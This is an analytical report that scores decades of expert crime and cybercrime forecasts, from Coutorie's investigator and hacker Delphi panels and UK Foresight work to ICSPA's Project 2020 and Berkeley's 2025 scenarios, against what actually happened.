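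Other predictions have no usable deadline, or one that is still far off. One was that private guards would "eventually" take over as much as half of police work. Another was that large departments would stop needing universities for their research in about 60 years, or around 2049. Tafoya also said in 1995, in a remark kept in Elon University's database of predictions, that it wouldn't be long before criminals "outstrip our ability to keep up with them". A foreword to the Home Office's *The future of netcrime now* (2004), the report of a British Delphi panel, shows that officials still had this worry nine years later, but nobody has said how to measure whether it has come true.

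Half of one forecast therefore came true, two forecasts were false alarms, and the outcomes of several others are unknown. This is not a fair measure of the panel's overall record, because the panellists agreed on 17 statements, and journalists and abstract writers naturally pick out the dramatic ones.

### Coutorie's two panels

Tafoya questioned people who study or run police forces. Nine years later, Larry Coutorie gave the same questionnaires to similar experts and to hackers. His study is a rare direct comparison of investigators and offenders as forecasters. According to the abstract of Coutorie's *Future of High-Technology Crime* (1995), nine participants had traditional law enforcement backgrounds and the other seven were highly skilled hackers, some of whom had engaged in illegal activities.

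The law enforcement group expected criminals to use computers mainly as tools for committing crimes, and put less emphasis on attacks against stored information. The hackers thought computers and their data were more likely to be the target. Both groups thought the police would need better training and different recruits.

The following details come from second-hand descriptions of the study, which deserve less trust than the abstract. Coutorie asked the panels about the next ten years in three rounds. He ran the panels separately, so participants saw only their own group's earlier answers. The groups differed markedly from the first round on, but by the end they agreed on a list of likely crimes: attacks on computer systems over telecommunications lines, financial fraud, theft or manipulation of data, software piracy and computer-assisted counterfeiting. They also agreed that private companies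 would have to protect their own systems and would often carry out the first investigation.

If these descriptions are accurate, both groups thought of the same broad types of crime but differed in emphasis. The investigators were better at foreseeing that ordinary theft and fraud would move onto computers, and the hackers at foreseeing that the data itself would be worth stealing.

### Scoring the investigators and the hackers

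All the main crimes on the shared list became much more common over the following ten to 15 years. Muramoto's survey of the problem, from the month the ten-year period began, shows that they all already existed when the panels met.

| Crime | Already known by early 1995 | What followed by 2010 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by computer | False electronic tax returns, costing the US government at least $1 billion a year | Auction fraud, and "phishing" emails that trick people into giving up passwords | Growth, but not the methods |
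| Data theft | Criminal use of confidential databases | Thefts of tens of millions of card numbers at a time | Growth, but not the scale |
| Piracy | Copying of commercial software | Mass sharing of music and films, starting with Napster in 1999 | Growth, but for the wrong goods |
| Attacks over networks | The Morris program and the Milnet break-in | Worldwide outbreaks such as the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 | Growth |

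Someone designing defences in 1995 would have learned from the list which general areas to watch, but little about what to watch for in them. "Software piracy", for instance, would have directed attention to people copying office programs, but the people whose copying disrupted the music business were mostly students who weren't trying to make money.

The investigators and the hackers can each claim to have been right about their main disagreement. The investigators have the better case by number of victims, since most victims of computer crime in those years suffered some kind of fraud. The hackers' answer is more impressive as foresight, because computer fraud was already costing billions in 1995, while the large-scale theft of personal data had hardly begun.

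The distinction doesn't hold up very well, though. It matches one the FBI used at the time, which Muramoto quotes, between computers as "crime tools" and "crime targets". In the thefts from the American retailer TJX, which the company disclosed in 2007, intruders broke into its network and took the details of more than 45 million payment cards. Criminals then used stolen card data to buy goods and withdraw cash. The computers were a target in the break-in and a tool in the fraud, and neither crime would have made money without the other. An expert who described this whole sequence in 1995 would have forecast better than either panel. WODC's *High-tech crime, soorten criminaliteit en hun daders*, a 2008 review for the Dutch justice ministry, also found high-tech crime hard to delimit because it is closely tied to traditional fraud and theft.

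### What 16 people can show

The panels were too small to establish how hackers in general differ from investigators in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven of the nine investigators (78%) and two of the seven hackers (29%) had stressed computers as tools. Even if the two populations held identical views, a split at least this unusual would occur about one time in eight, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples.

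Even that calculation would apply only to the first round. After that, panellists had seen the answers of others in their group, so their own answers were no longer independent. When each group sees only its own answers, the usual convergence can turn a slight initial difference between the groups into two firm and opposed consensuses. The early divergence in Coutorie's study is therefore better evidence than the final one.

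The groups differed in knowledge as well as in their relation to the law. Hackers know more about how computers fail, while investigators see the cases that victims report. Only some of the hackers had broken the law. To find out whether offending itself improves forecasts, Coutorie would have needed a third group, such as security engineers with the hackers' skills but a clean record.

In the study, people described as experts on the same subject gave answers that reflected their own work, before anyone could influence them. An organiser who had asked only one of these groups would have got a list with the wrong balance and had no way to tell. We can't tell from the study whether the hackers were better forecasters, because it contains no probabilities and only one clear disagreement.

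### The California police studies

If police experts share a blind spot, it should also appear in other police panels. California's Command College, a course for senior police officers, required its students to write studies of the future, and two of these are available in full, including the panels' numbers. Both carry a notice that they do not predict the future, but they also give probabilities for events by given dates, so it's reasonable to check those against what happened.

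Lentini, a lieutenant in the city of Brea, asked in 1990 how abuse of police computers would affect medium-sized departments by 2000. The 11 panellists included programmers, systems analysts, a bank's computer security specialist and a Treasury investigator. Starting from 13 trends and 11 events that Lentini had drawn from reading and interviews, they narrowed each list to five and put probabilities on the events. Their medians for 2000 were:

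- 100% that a disgruntled employee would sabotage a police system
- 85% that someone would successfully sue a police department after an intruder exposed confidential records
- 65% that a harmless-looking program would secretly collect passwords and send them to its designer
- 55% that organised crime would make police records a priority
- 55% that outsiders would use information tapped from a police computer to commit a crime

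The forecast about stolen passwords came true. The ILOVEYOU worm, for example, tried to install a program that stole them. Computer scientists had been describing such "Trojan horses" since the 1970s, but the panel was right to expect them in ordinary crime. The outcomes of the other four forecasts are best treated as unknown. Lentini found that experts would privately discuss break-ins at police departments that they were "not eager to make public", so a lack of published cases is weak evidence that the forecasts were wrong. A median of 100% was still a mistake, whatever the outcome, because no evidence available in 1990 could justify certainty.

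Muramoto's panel was much closer to Coutorie's law enforcement group. It included police officers, prosecutors' staff, an FBI agent, a Secret Service agent and corporate security managers, and most of them investigated computer crime for a living. They met in person and used the nominal group technique, in which people write down ideas privately, discuss them and then vote in secret. They proposed 38 events and kept ten. Three computer crime experts then estimated how each event would change the chances of the others, and a computer program used those estimates to adjust the probabilities. Six of the ten events are clear enough to score.

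| Event by 2003 | Panel's median | After adjustment | Occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small police agencies pool resources against computer crime | 65% | 91% | Yes |
| Terrorists disrupt air traffic control computers and people die | 80% | 51% | No |
| Smart cards replace cash and credit cards | 75% | 42% | No |
| New law raises penalties for high-technology crime | 90% | 79% | Yes |
| Phone companies offer a personal number that works anywhere in the country | 40% | 43% | Yes, in effect, with mobile phones |
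| State taxes computer sales to pay for police training | 90% | 74% | No |

The medians give a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Part of the poor score comes from how the medians were calculated. Several panellists expected certain events only after 2003, and Muramoto writes that this pushed some medians well above what the group really believed. Using the lower figures that Muramoto considered more representative for smart cards and penalties improves the score to about 0.37. The adjusted probabilities score 0.23. Six events are far too few to show that the adjustment works in general, but here it helped mostly by making the panel's forecasts less confident.

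Only one of the six errors concerns a crime, a terrorist attack on the air traffic computers. The panel knew that these computers were old and poorly protected, and some of the equipment still ran on vacuum tubes. The majority inferred from this weakness that terrorists would attack. A few panellists gave low probabilities because they thought terrorists were unlikely to have the skill. The terrorists who attacked American aviation in September 2001 took over the aircraft with knives.

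The California panels do not show a shared police bias on the question that divided Coutorie's groups. Lentini's panel predicted attacks on stored data, as the hackers did, but it consisted largely of computer staff and was asked about nothing else. Muramoto's investigators expected electronic payment fraud to attract organised crime and criminal use of confidential databases to grow.

The police-led forecasts agree more on who would commit the crimes. The forecasters expected the kinds of offender they already knew to start using computers. Tafoya described the offender as a prosperous professional, Lentini's panel thought organised crime would more likely than not go after police records, and Muramoto's panel expected "organized crime families" to hire hackers. Criminals did start paying hackers, but many of the buyers and sellers were strangers who met on internet forums, not members of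 the same criminal organisation.

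## The British government panel that pictured crime in 2020

In April 1999 the British government set up a far larger exercise than the American panels, with instructions to look as far as 20 years ahead. According to the official abstract of the Foresight Crime Prevention Panel's *Turning the Corner* (2000), five task forces included people from business, universities, science, charities, the police and government. The panel published a discussion document, *Just Around the Corner*, earlier in 2000, and worked on its recommendations until March 2002.

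It also drew on a Delphi exercise. Department of Justice Canada's *Predicting Crime*, a review of crime forecasts, describes two questionnaires sent to 80 experts in policing, insurance, loss adjustment, science and computing. One question asked how likely it was that some companies would defraud customers while selling goods over the internet, on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". One dishonest company anywhere would make "definitely" correct, and the question had no date, so even a unanimous answer would have been no use to a police planner.

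### The crime harvest

The panel's approach owed much to the criminologist Ken Pease, who thought that societies keep making the same mistake with new products. *Criminology and the crystal ball* (Grundy, Rogerson and Pease, 1998) divides this mistake into three phases. Someone introduces an innovation without thinking about crime, offenders reap a "crime harvest", and someone then adds protection that could have been there from the start. For example, the makers of early plastic windows put the strips that hold the glass on the outside. Burglars learned to prise the strips off, and the makers redesigned the windows.

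Mobile phones went through the same phases while the panel was working. Robberies recorded by police in England and Wales rose 28% in 2001–02, partly because so many people now carried a phone worth stealing. The networks then began blocking stolen handsets, and in 2002 Parliament made it a crime to change a phone's identifying number.

The panel wanted manufacturers to skip the middle phase. Ekblom gave the example of the British insurers' laboratory at Thatcham, where staff attacked new car models to see how well the cars resisted thieves. The panel wanted wider methods of "attack testing" for other products.

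Grundy and colleagues claim that the three phases "invariably" occur and can be found in every innovation one can think of. But the innovations that come to mind are the ones that led to crime, because people forget the harmless ones. The pattern also predicts only that some crime will follow, and a designer needs to know which crime. Grundy and colleagues did name three harvests they expected, so we can check how well the idea works when applied in advance.

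**The euro.** The panel expected a crime harvest from the new currency "unless very carefully managed". The European Central Bank counted about 167,000 forged notes in 2002, the first year of euro cash, and about 550,000 in 2003. These were few compared with the several billion genuine notes, and forgers had copied the old currencies too. The forecast could hardly have failed, because a large crime harvest would have confirmed it and a small one would have shown careful management. Central banks did manage the new currency carefully, but they had been planning the notes' security for years and didn't need the warning.

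**The year 2000 bug.** Many older computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that they would fail on 1 January 2000. Grundy and colleagues noted that fraudsters were already selling fake repairs, so that part required no foresight. They predicted that saboteurs would strike on the day because everyone would blame the bug. That prediction was a false alarm. Disguised sabotage is hard to detect, but so few systems broke down that it would have been hard to pass off as the bug.

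**Digital television.** Grundy and colleagues were right that digital television would attract criminals and wrong about what they would steal. They thought that a distinctive aerial would show burglars which homes had the new equipment. But broadcasters began giving the decoder boxes away in 1999, so the boxes had little resale value. Pirates instead sold forged viewing cards for the pay-television company ITV Digital before it collapsed in 2002.

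The panel did better on this point. According to the Department of Justice Canada's summary, *Turning the Corner* predicted that the signals that carry entertainment would become targets themselves. But pirates had been cracking the codes of satellite channels for years, so the report was predicting that an existing crime would grow.

### The forecasts for 2020

The Independent's *Robocop crimes spell end for Inspector Morse* lists many of the predictions in *Just Around the Corner*. The table compares the main ones with what happened.

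| Forecast for 2020 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The most profitable crimes are electronic | Fraud and computer misuse reached about 45% of surveyed crime, but illegal drugs may have earned more | Unknown for profit |
| Identities become a target for crime | British organisations reported more than 220,000 identity frauds in 2019 | Hit for growth |
| Electronic crime replaces burglary and car theft, because hidden trackers protect goods | Burglary and vehicle theft fell by more than half | Right result, mostly wrong reason |
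| People without computer skills turn to violence and disorder | Surveyed violence fell by more than half | False alarm |
| Older people with computer skills become master criminals | The hackers whom police caught were mostly young | False alarm |
| One person can do damage once limited to career criminals | Teenagers helped to break into the telecoms company TalkTalk in 2015 | Hit, but already true in 1988 |
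| Police get a suspect's description from DNA | Laboratories can predict eye and hair colour, but not a reliable face | Partly right |
| Police retrieve the memories of murder victims | Nobody can do this | False alarm |

The best official measure is the Crime Survey for England and Wales, in which interviewers ask people about crimes they have suffered. It estimated 10.2 million offences in the year to March 2020, of which 3.7 million were fraud and 0.9 million computer misuse, mainly hacking and viruses. In the year to March 2025, 4.2 million of an estimated 9.4 million offences were fraud. Johnson (2024) says online fraud and related offences are as common as all "traditional" crime, though some of the fraud in the survey involved no computer.

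These figures can't show how much electronic crime grew after the panel met, because interviewers only began asking about fraud and computer misuse in 2015. That gap is a point in the panel's favour, since the panel had identified this kind of crime as a growing threat 15 years before the official survey covered it.

The panel's claim was about profit, however, whereas the survey counts incidents. Carol Black's 2020 review for the Home Office valued the illegal drug trade at £9.4 billion a year. Banks reported that fraudsters stole about £1.3 billion from their customers in 2020. The two figures aren't comparable, since drug dealers pay for their stock and the banks' figure leaves out most fraud against businesses and the state. Still, they make it doubtful that electronic crime had become the most profitable kind.

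The panel was right that identities would become more valuable to criminals, but it expected criminals to use counterfeit identities, extortion and violence. By 2020 many fraudsters persuaded people to send them money. Victims in Britain lost £479 million that year through bank payments they made themselves. Better identity checks would have stopped few of these payments, because the person making them was the real customer. Some criminals did use force. By 2022 the City of London police had reports of muggers who made people unlock their phones and then transferred their cryptocurrency.

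The panel correctly predicted that burglary and car theft would fall. Home Office statisticians, using a model based on consumer spending, had expected property crime to rise from 1999 to 2003, but the Department of Justice Canada notes that crime kept falling in 1999 and 2000. The panel's explanation was largely wrong, however. Car theft fell mostly because of electronic immobilisers, which were compulsory in new cars before the panel first met. The forecast was also ambiguous. The abstract of *Turning the Corner* says property crime may decrease, but the Department of Justice Canada reports that the paper also warns that expensive technology might draw more burglars to people's homes, so either a rise or a fall in burglary would have fit the forecast.

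The panel's worst error was about violence. *Crime, Technology and the Future* (Davis and Pease, 2000) explains that the panel sorted all crime into two kinds, "acquisitive" crimes such as theft and fraud and "expressive" ones such as violence and vandalism. The panel then supposed that people who lacked the skills for electronic theft might turn to expressive crime. But fighting in the street doesn't replace the income a burglar loses when he can no longer sell stolen goods. Police recorded far more violence in 2020 than in 2000, but mostly because forces changed what they recorded.

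The panel argued that older people might turn to online crime because they would live longer, retire earlier and feel excluded from society, and because such crime needs no physical strength. This explains why pensioners could become hackers, but gives little reason to think that many would want to. The California police panel made the same mistake about terrorists and air traffic computers. In 2015 the National Crime Agency put the average age of suspects in its cybercrime investigations at 17. Police catch few online offenders, and those they catch may be younger than the rest, but nothing suggests that many elderly offenders go undetected. The panel wrote only, though, that there was "no reason why" such criminals might not emerge.

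Some of the report's most quoted predictions came from its short stories about a couple called Meg and Joe. In The Independent's *Britain 2020?*, cash disappeared in 2009, an automatic pilot drives Meg's car, and a robber sprays herself with cheap scent to fool police odour detectors. The robber carries a "credit siphon" that moves money from a victim's smart card to an anonymous one. In fact, people in Britain still made about one in six payments with cash in 2020.

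Scoring these stories as forecasts would be unfair, because the full report contained two scenarios, one of a socially divided Britain and a much more positive one of an inclusive Britain. This description comes from *Re: UK govt 'Foresight' on 2020* (2000), a mailing list post by a reader who had tracked down the report and was replying to a newspaper article that described Meg and Joe living behind barbed wire.

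### The Cyber Trust project

The Foresight programme returned to electronic crime in 2003 with a project that consulted 260 experts, more than 45 of them scientists. Foresight's *Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention* (2004) summarises the results, including three scenarios for 2018 by the research institute RAND Europe. The scenarios differed in how resilient computer systems were, how much control people had over their own data, and how far developments were planned collectively.

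*Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention*, the RAND Europe report by Botterman, Cave and colleagues (2004), describes how they used the scenarios. Three groups of officials, business people and others each spent a session imagining that they lived in one of the three worlds. They listed what was good and bad about it, then worked out what people should have done differently in the years before. Comparing the groups showed which advice made sense in all three worlds and which depended on the future that came about. Botterman and colleagues do not claim that any of the scenarios might happen, so none can count as a hit or a false alarm.

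The project's picture of crime was wrong, by the programme's own account. Foresight's *Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention* (2009), a review of the project's effects, reports that the project's experts had concentrated on hackers who attacked famous websites to win admiration, and missed the change to criminals who hide and steal from huge numbers of ordinary people. Several contributors to the review attributed this to bad luck, because most of the research was done in 2002 and 2003, and criminals only began to use phishing and malicious software for profit on a large scale in late 2003. Contributors accepted that the team could not reasonably have anticipated the change.

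That excuse is too generous, because the Crime Prevention Panel, in the same programme, had predicted profitable electronic crime three years earlier, and the scenario sessions took place in January and February 2004, after the phishing had begun. A more likely explanation is that the project never got the financial sector to take part for long. The sector's fraud staff would have been among the first to see the new crimes. The review treats the sector's absence only as a limit on the project's influence, but the absence probably also affected what the experts thought about.

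### Influence and accuracy

Official reviewers mostly looked at what the project had led other people to do. Foresight's one-year review, *Cyber trust and crime prevention* (2006), checked a list of promised activities and recorded, for instance, that the Cabinet Office had held three of six planned workshops. It conceded that "direct performance measurement is difficult" for work on the future. The 2009 review found that Britain's research councils credited the project, "directly or indirectly", with influencing about £60 million of research funding, including 30 research projects. Government departments had largely put the project aside, mainly because the officials who knew about it had moved to other jobs.

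The £60 million is a weak measure even of influence. Not all the research seems related to the project's main themes, according to a footnote. Foresight's own staff carried out the review, and only about 30% of the roughly 140 people they approached took part. People who had enjoyed the project or won grants through it were probably keener to reply.

The figure does not measure accuracy, because a mistaken forecast can attract as much money as a correct one. This project attracted money despite missing the most important change in its field. Good advice can also have very little effect. The Crime Prevention Panel's recommendation of a national strategy against electronic crime looks sound in hindsight, and the UK Government accepted it "as a matter of urgency" in *Criminal Justice* (2001). The trade secretary told Parliament that the panel had produced a framework for the strategy (Hansard,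 2002). In 2004 a minister wrote that the Home Office was developing one, but the Home Office did not publish its cyber crime strategy until 2010.

It can also be hard to tell who influenced a policy. When the trade magazine Building reported on *Turning the Corner*, the Home Office minister Charles Clarke pointed to a new high-tech crime unit that the government had already created, with £25 million and 80 "cybercops".

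Defenders of foresight can reply that accuracy was never the aim. Grundy and colleagues argue that it matters less if a prediction turns out wrong, and that the best predictions turn out wrong because somebody acted on them. They compare their work to the fatigue tests that aircraft makers run on new models. If a test leads the maker to strengthen a wing and the wing then never breaks, the test has not failed.

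The comparison is good, but it sets a higher standard than the reviewers applied. An aircraft maker can show which part cracked in the test and how the engineers strengthened it. A crime forecast needs similar evidence that somebody acted on it and that the action worked. Grants and workshops are not evidence of either. The forecast also has to be right about the method, or people will protect the wrong thing. Locking up every household's digital television in Britain in 1998 would not have stopped pirates from selling forged viewing cards.

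## Two cybercrime scenario projects checked by their own authors

Foresight's reviewers mostly asked how much research and activity the British scenarios had led to. Two teams that later wrote cybercrime scenarios checked whether they had described the future correctly. One team gave itself 84%. The other admitted that it had left out ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

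### Project 2020

The International Cyber Security Protection Alliance (ICSPA) started Project 2020 in 2012 to anticipate cybercrime eight years ahead. Victoria Baines led the work at Europol's European Cybercrime Centre, and the security company Trend Micro took part. According to ABI Research's *Project 2020* (2013), the City of London Police and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also took part. ICSPA's white paper, *Project 2020*, came out in September 2013.

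Trend Micro first condensed security companies' reports into 22 features of the 2012 threat landscape, such as hacktivism, data-stealing programs and "crime as a service". Trend Micro later recalled that this baseline also drew on predictions for the coming year. A team at Europol then read scientific abstracts and other open sources about emerging technologies, and ICSPA held two workshops. The team mapped how the technologies might affect one another and what openings that would give criminals, then turned the map into stories set in 2020. A review panel from government, industry and universities commented on the draft, and nobody assigned probabilities at any stage.

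One story follows Kinuko, a 23-year-old who sees advertisements and her friends' whereabouts through her contact lenses. In another, thieves reroute a robot maker's stock in transit. In a third, an attack on a traffic control centre has killed people in a country called South Sylvania. In a 2024 lecture at Gresham College, Baines explained why the project used stories. As a police analyst, Baines had noticed that criminals took up most new technology almost as soon as it appeared, so it made sense to read patents to see what was coming. But technologies change each other's prospects, and someone who studies each one alone will overlook crimes that need two of them.

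ICSPA sorted the threats in the stories into seven categories: breaking into systems for gain, eavesdropping by spies, tampering with information or networks, destroying data, hijacking other people's computing power, dealing in fakes, and hiding from detection. It also named 17 specific activities that might become "more apparent" by 2020.

Five of these involve computing infrastructure: denial-of-service attacks launched from cloud servers, botnets (networks of hijacked machines) that move from devices to the cloud, criminal hosting spread over many places, physical attacks on data centres, and electronic attacks on power, transport and data services. Six involve money, identity and information: theft of tiny payments, a black market in virtual goods, defeating biometric logins, targeted identity theft, reputation manipulation, and criminals' use of big data to gather intelligence. The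 other six are a market for devices that scramble mood recognition, fraud using augmented reality, misuse of drones and robots, hacked cars and wearables that injure people, "malware for humans", and wars between cyber gangs.

### Where the 84% comes from

Baines described the results of Project 2020 at a 2022 meeting of M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse. According to M3AAWG, the participants had found that 84% of the cybercrimes they anticipated had appeared. The forecasters were therefore judging their own forecasts. *Project 2030* (Baines and Ferguson, 2021) describes the underlying review as "by the authors", and Rik Ferguson, of Trend Micro, had also worked on Project 2020. Trend Micro announced the review as an opportunity to assess Project 2020 "objectively".

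The 84% figure can't be a simple count of the 17 activities, because 14 out of 17 is 82% and 15 is 88%. If each item was scored right or wrong, the shortest list that can produce 84% has 19 items. M3AAWG doesn't report which items the reviewers counted or how they scored forecasts that were half right, so the score means little.

How much was already happening when the project began also matters. ICSPA acknowledged that the "vast majority" of its threat categories were present to some degree in 2012. A forecast that criminals will still break into computers eight years from now is correct but almost useless, like the forecasts of familiar crimes on the invented panel's list.

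A forecaster who had simply repeated the 2012 list for 2020 would have been right about roughly half of it, even on a strict reading. For their next project, Baines and Ferguson compiled the features that Europol, ENISA and Interpol reported for 2020. Eleven of the 22 items on the 2012 baseline reappear there in nearly the same words, including social engineering, data-stealing trojans and crime as a service. Some of the match may come from habit, since people from the same company helped to draw up both lists, but most of these threats obviously did persist.

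### Scoring the list again

The table scores every second item on ICSPA's list of 17, starting with the first, so that nobody could pick the easy ones. The verdicts are this report author's own reading and are unrelated to the 84%.

| Threat on the 2013 list | Seen by 2012? | By the end of 2020 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market for scramblers of mood recognition and contactless signals | No | Shops sold wallets that shield bank cards, but there was no sign of a black market in scramblers | Did not appear |
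| Botnets move from devices to the cloud | On a small scale | Criminals hijacked cloud servers, but large botnets such as Mirai (2016) ran on cameras and routers | Partly right |
| Distributed criminal hosting | Yes | Police shut down one such network, Avalanche, in 2016 after about seven years | Appeared |
| Electronic attacks on critical infrastructure | Yes, the Stuxnet worm had damaged Iranian centrifuges | Hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015 | Appeared |
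| Tricks that defeat biometric checks | In laboratories | A Brazilian doctor clocked in absent colleagues with silicone fingers | Isolated cases |
| Cyber gang wars | Yes, one banking trojan deleted its rival | Programs that mined cryptocurrency removed competitors from infected machines | Appeared |
| Targeted identity theft | Yes | Hackers took over Barack Obama's and Joe Biden's Twitter accounts to run a bitcoin scam | Appeared |
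| Frauds and attacks using augmented reality | No | Robbers in Missouri used the game Pokémon Go to lure victims | Isolated cases |
| Hacked devices that cause physical harm | In laboratories | Researchers took control of a moving Jeep in 2015 | Demonstrated only |

Four of the nine threats (44%) clearly appeared. A generous scorer who accepted a single case, a partial match or a laboratory demonstration could count eight (89%) from the same facts. An honest scorer could therefore reach a score like 84% by asking whether anything like each threat had happened, without setting a minimum scale.

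Nine items are a small sample, and another reader might well judge one or two of them differently. That little of this was new is harder to dispute. Of the four threats that clearly appeared, only the attacks on infrastructure had an important new element, because hackers had not previously caused a confirmed blackout. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers, rather than ordinary criminals, over the Ukrainian attacks.

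### Crimes that were not on the list

Even a strict percentage of this kind cannot reflect crimes that the list left out. Baines and Ferguson's summary of 2020 includes four crimes that had become much more prominent since 2012. One is ransomware, and another is business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier and asks an employee to make a payment. The other two are SIM swapping, in which a criminal gets a phone company to transfer the victim's number and then receives the victim's login codes, and cryptojacking, which means using other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

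The white paper covers cryptojacking reasonably well under "misuse of processing power". It contains nothing about the other three beyond general warnings about identity theft and the manipulation of employees. These omissions were significant. In 2020, Americans reported to the FBI about $1.8 billion in losses from business email compromise, more than from any other type of internet crime. Four crimes chosen with hindsight are not a fair sample, but one out of four is far below 84%.

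The absence of ransomware from the white paper is particularly strange. The words "ransomware" and "extortion" do not occur in it, although Europol and the Spanish police had announced in February 2013 that they had broken up a gang whose program locked people's computers and displayed a fake police fine. CryptoLocker, which encrypted files and demanded payment for the key, appeared in September 2013, the same month as the white paper.

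The way the team built its scenarios probably explains much of this. The team started from emerging technologies, such as augmented reality, medical implants and smart transport, and asked what criminals might do with them. ICSPA also chose to assume that people would adopt these technologies quickly, though it conceded that the pace might be "somewhat ambitious". The frauds that depended on augmented-reality lenses could not happen because the lenses did not arrive. Business email compromise needed only email and a bank account, so searching scientific abstracts for new technology would not have turned it up.

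### The successor, Project 2030

Baines and Ferguson repeated the exercise for Trend Micro in 2021 and corrected part of the omission by including extortion and influence operations among their eight categories of criminal activity. Both were already prominent by then, so adding them shows that Baines and Ferguson had learned from the previous decade but is little evidence of how well they could foresee the next one.

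They again built a baseline from current reports, this time from three international organisations and nine security companies. In Trend Micro's *Cybercrime Today and the Future* (2021), Ferguson says the team took the companies' 12-month predictions and "kind of boiled them down". Such predictions are a sensible guide to the next year. But the companies sell protection against the threats they describe and read one another's reports, so agreement among the nine is weaker evidence than it looks.

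The new part was an online survey, completed by 101 specialists in security, data protection, criminal justice and other fields. They rated statements about 2030 as too ambitious, about right or not ambitious enough. For example, 63% agreed that cybersecurity would largely consist of AI attacking and AI defending, and 54% agreed that countries would launch cyberattacks on each other by mistake, with no human involved.

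Baines later told the Gresham College audience that asking experts and following their consensus was "otherwise known as the Delphi technique". That is a loose use of the term, because Baines and Ferguson describe one survey and a live conference poll, with no further rounds. More importantly, the multiple-choice statements covered technologies such as printed food, driverless vehicles and quantum computers, and none was about what criminals would do. Baines and Ferguson worked out the crimes themselves, using dates for the technology that the experts had checked. An open question at the end did ask what would keep security professionals awake at night.

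Some of that reasoning is specific enough to check in 2030. Baines and Ferguson expect criminals to sell AI tools that let a person with little or no technical skill run a cybercrime business, and more offenders to manage such tools while fewer hack. This forecast is useful because it could turn out to be wrong. They also write that a live deepfake of a relative calling to ask for money "cannot be ruled out", which can't be tested because no outcome would contradict it.

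### Four worlds for 2025

In 2018 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and CNA's Institute for Public Research developed four scenarios for 2025. Each describes a different world, whereas Project 2020 described a single world from several viewpoints. Merrill and Weber (2025) summarise the scenarios in *Cybersecurity futures 2025*, a review of their own project.

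- In "Quantum leap", governments try to stop quantum computers from spreading, as they do with nuclear weapons. They fail, and criminal networks get the technology too.
- In "The new wiggle room", sensors and machine learning record people's lives so exactly that the small ambiguities which smooth social and business life disappear. People respond by adopting several fluid digital identities, which are hard to verify.
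- In "Barlow's revenge", catastrophic security failures split the world. Some governments hand control of the internet to large technology companies, and others make it an instrument of the state.
- In "Trust us", companies turn their security over to SafetyNet, an AI network that detects intrusions and repairs flaws in real time. People must choose between this closely watched environment and the older internet, which is more private and less safe.

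Merrill and Weber credited the scenarios with anticipating that technology would advance in sudden jumps, as generative AI did after 2022, and that governments would come to treat computer chips, AI and quantum research as national assets. Both are fair descriptions of what happened, but neither is a forecast of a crime, so a security manager who believed both in 2018 would not have known what to defend against.

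They listed two trends as underestimated. Companies and governments had become intertwined faster than expected, as in the case of OpenAI, and fake images and video had made identity far more contested. To support the second point, they cited a World Economic Forum survey in which 47% of organisations named attackers' use of generative AI as their main concern. The survey measured concern, which may or may not reflect the number of attacks.

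Merrill and Weber say they missed ransomware and the movement of researchers between companies. They say they couldn't have foreseen the pandemic or attacks through suppliers, such as the one on the software company SolarWinds, whose customers installed an update that hackers had tampered with.

The last item, the SolarWinds attack, is in the wrong group. That particular attack was unforeseeable, but similar attacks had already happened, so leaving out attacks of that kind was a miss. In 2013, attackers reached the American retailer Target through a heating contractor. In June 2017, the year before the scenarios, the NotPetya malware spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and caused billions of dollars of damage around the world. The pandemic is a better candidate for the unforeseeable group, although epidemiologists had been warning about one for years and only the timing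 was unknowable.

The review also has no heading for scenario events that never happened. By 2025, criminal networks did not have useful quantum computers, and the internet had not split into a monitored half and a private one. Merrill and Weber support their claim about sudden jumps partly by noting that NIST brought forward its timetable for encryption that quantum computers can't break. This shows that the agency took the danger more seriously, but the scenario described criminals who already had useful quantum computers.

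### Ransomware as a business

Merrill and Weber criticise themselves most over ransomware, which they call "an ironic and unacceptable miss". They may call it ironic because Weber is a professor of political science. They say they concentrated on technologies and paid too little attention to how criminals organise themselves and what they stand to gain. They also concede that they failed to use the best knowledge available.

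Two researchers had described the basic mechanism of ransomware in 1996, and criminals were using it widely by the time of the Berkeley scenarios. The big change was that criminals divided the work. Under *ransomware as a service*, developers write the malicious program, run the payment site, and let other criminals, known as affiliates, use the program in exchange for a share of each ransom. The developers can leave the break-ins to affiliates, who don't need to be able to write such a program. Some affiliates buy access to a company's network from somebody who already has it instead of breaking in themselves. Trend Micro noted in 2021 that this trade in access was growing and that prices could be high.

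Specialisation made slower, more profitable attacks worthwhile. In older ransomware attacks, which Trend Micro describes as largely automated, one careless click led straight to a ransom note. By 2021, attackers were spending days or weeks inside a network looking for the most valuable data, and they set the ransom according to the company's revenue. They also copied the data before locking it and threatened to publish it, a method called double extortion. Each step used existing techniques.

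Merrill and Weber could have seen the start of this. A ransomware service called Cerber was recruiting affiliates in 2016, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England. Project 2020 had, in a sense, come even closer. Its baseline for 2012 included "crime as a service", and in its story about South Sylvania, an underground market sells tools for intrusion and data theft. The team had described half of the business model but didn't connect it with extortion.

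Someone who lists possible crimes with AI agents by going through what the agents can do could easily repeat this mistake. An agent's main effect might be to make one step of an existing criminal business cheaper, for example by negotiating with hundreds of victims at once. Someone who knows how the business makes its money is more likely to think of that than someone who knows the agent.

### Can anyone score a scenario?

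Both teams deny that their scenarios are predictions. ICSPA calls its stories "plausible in some parts of the world, as opposed to inevitable in all". In Trend Micro's *A Glimpse into the Future* (2021), Ferguson says that Project 2030 is "not a definitive vision of what will be". Merrill and Weber write that scenarios can't predict precisely but reveal decisions that people can take now. In a working paper on foresight, Wilner (2020) argues more generally that thinking through several futures tests an organisation's assumptions and prepares it, mentally and institutionally, for more than one of them.

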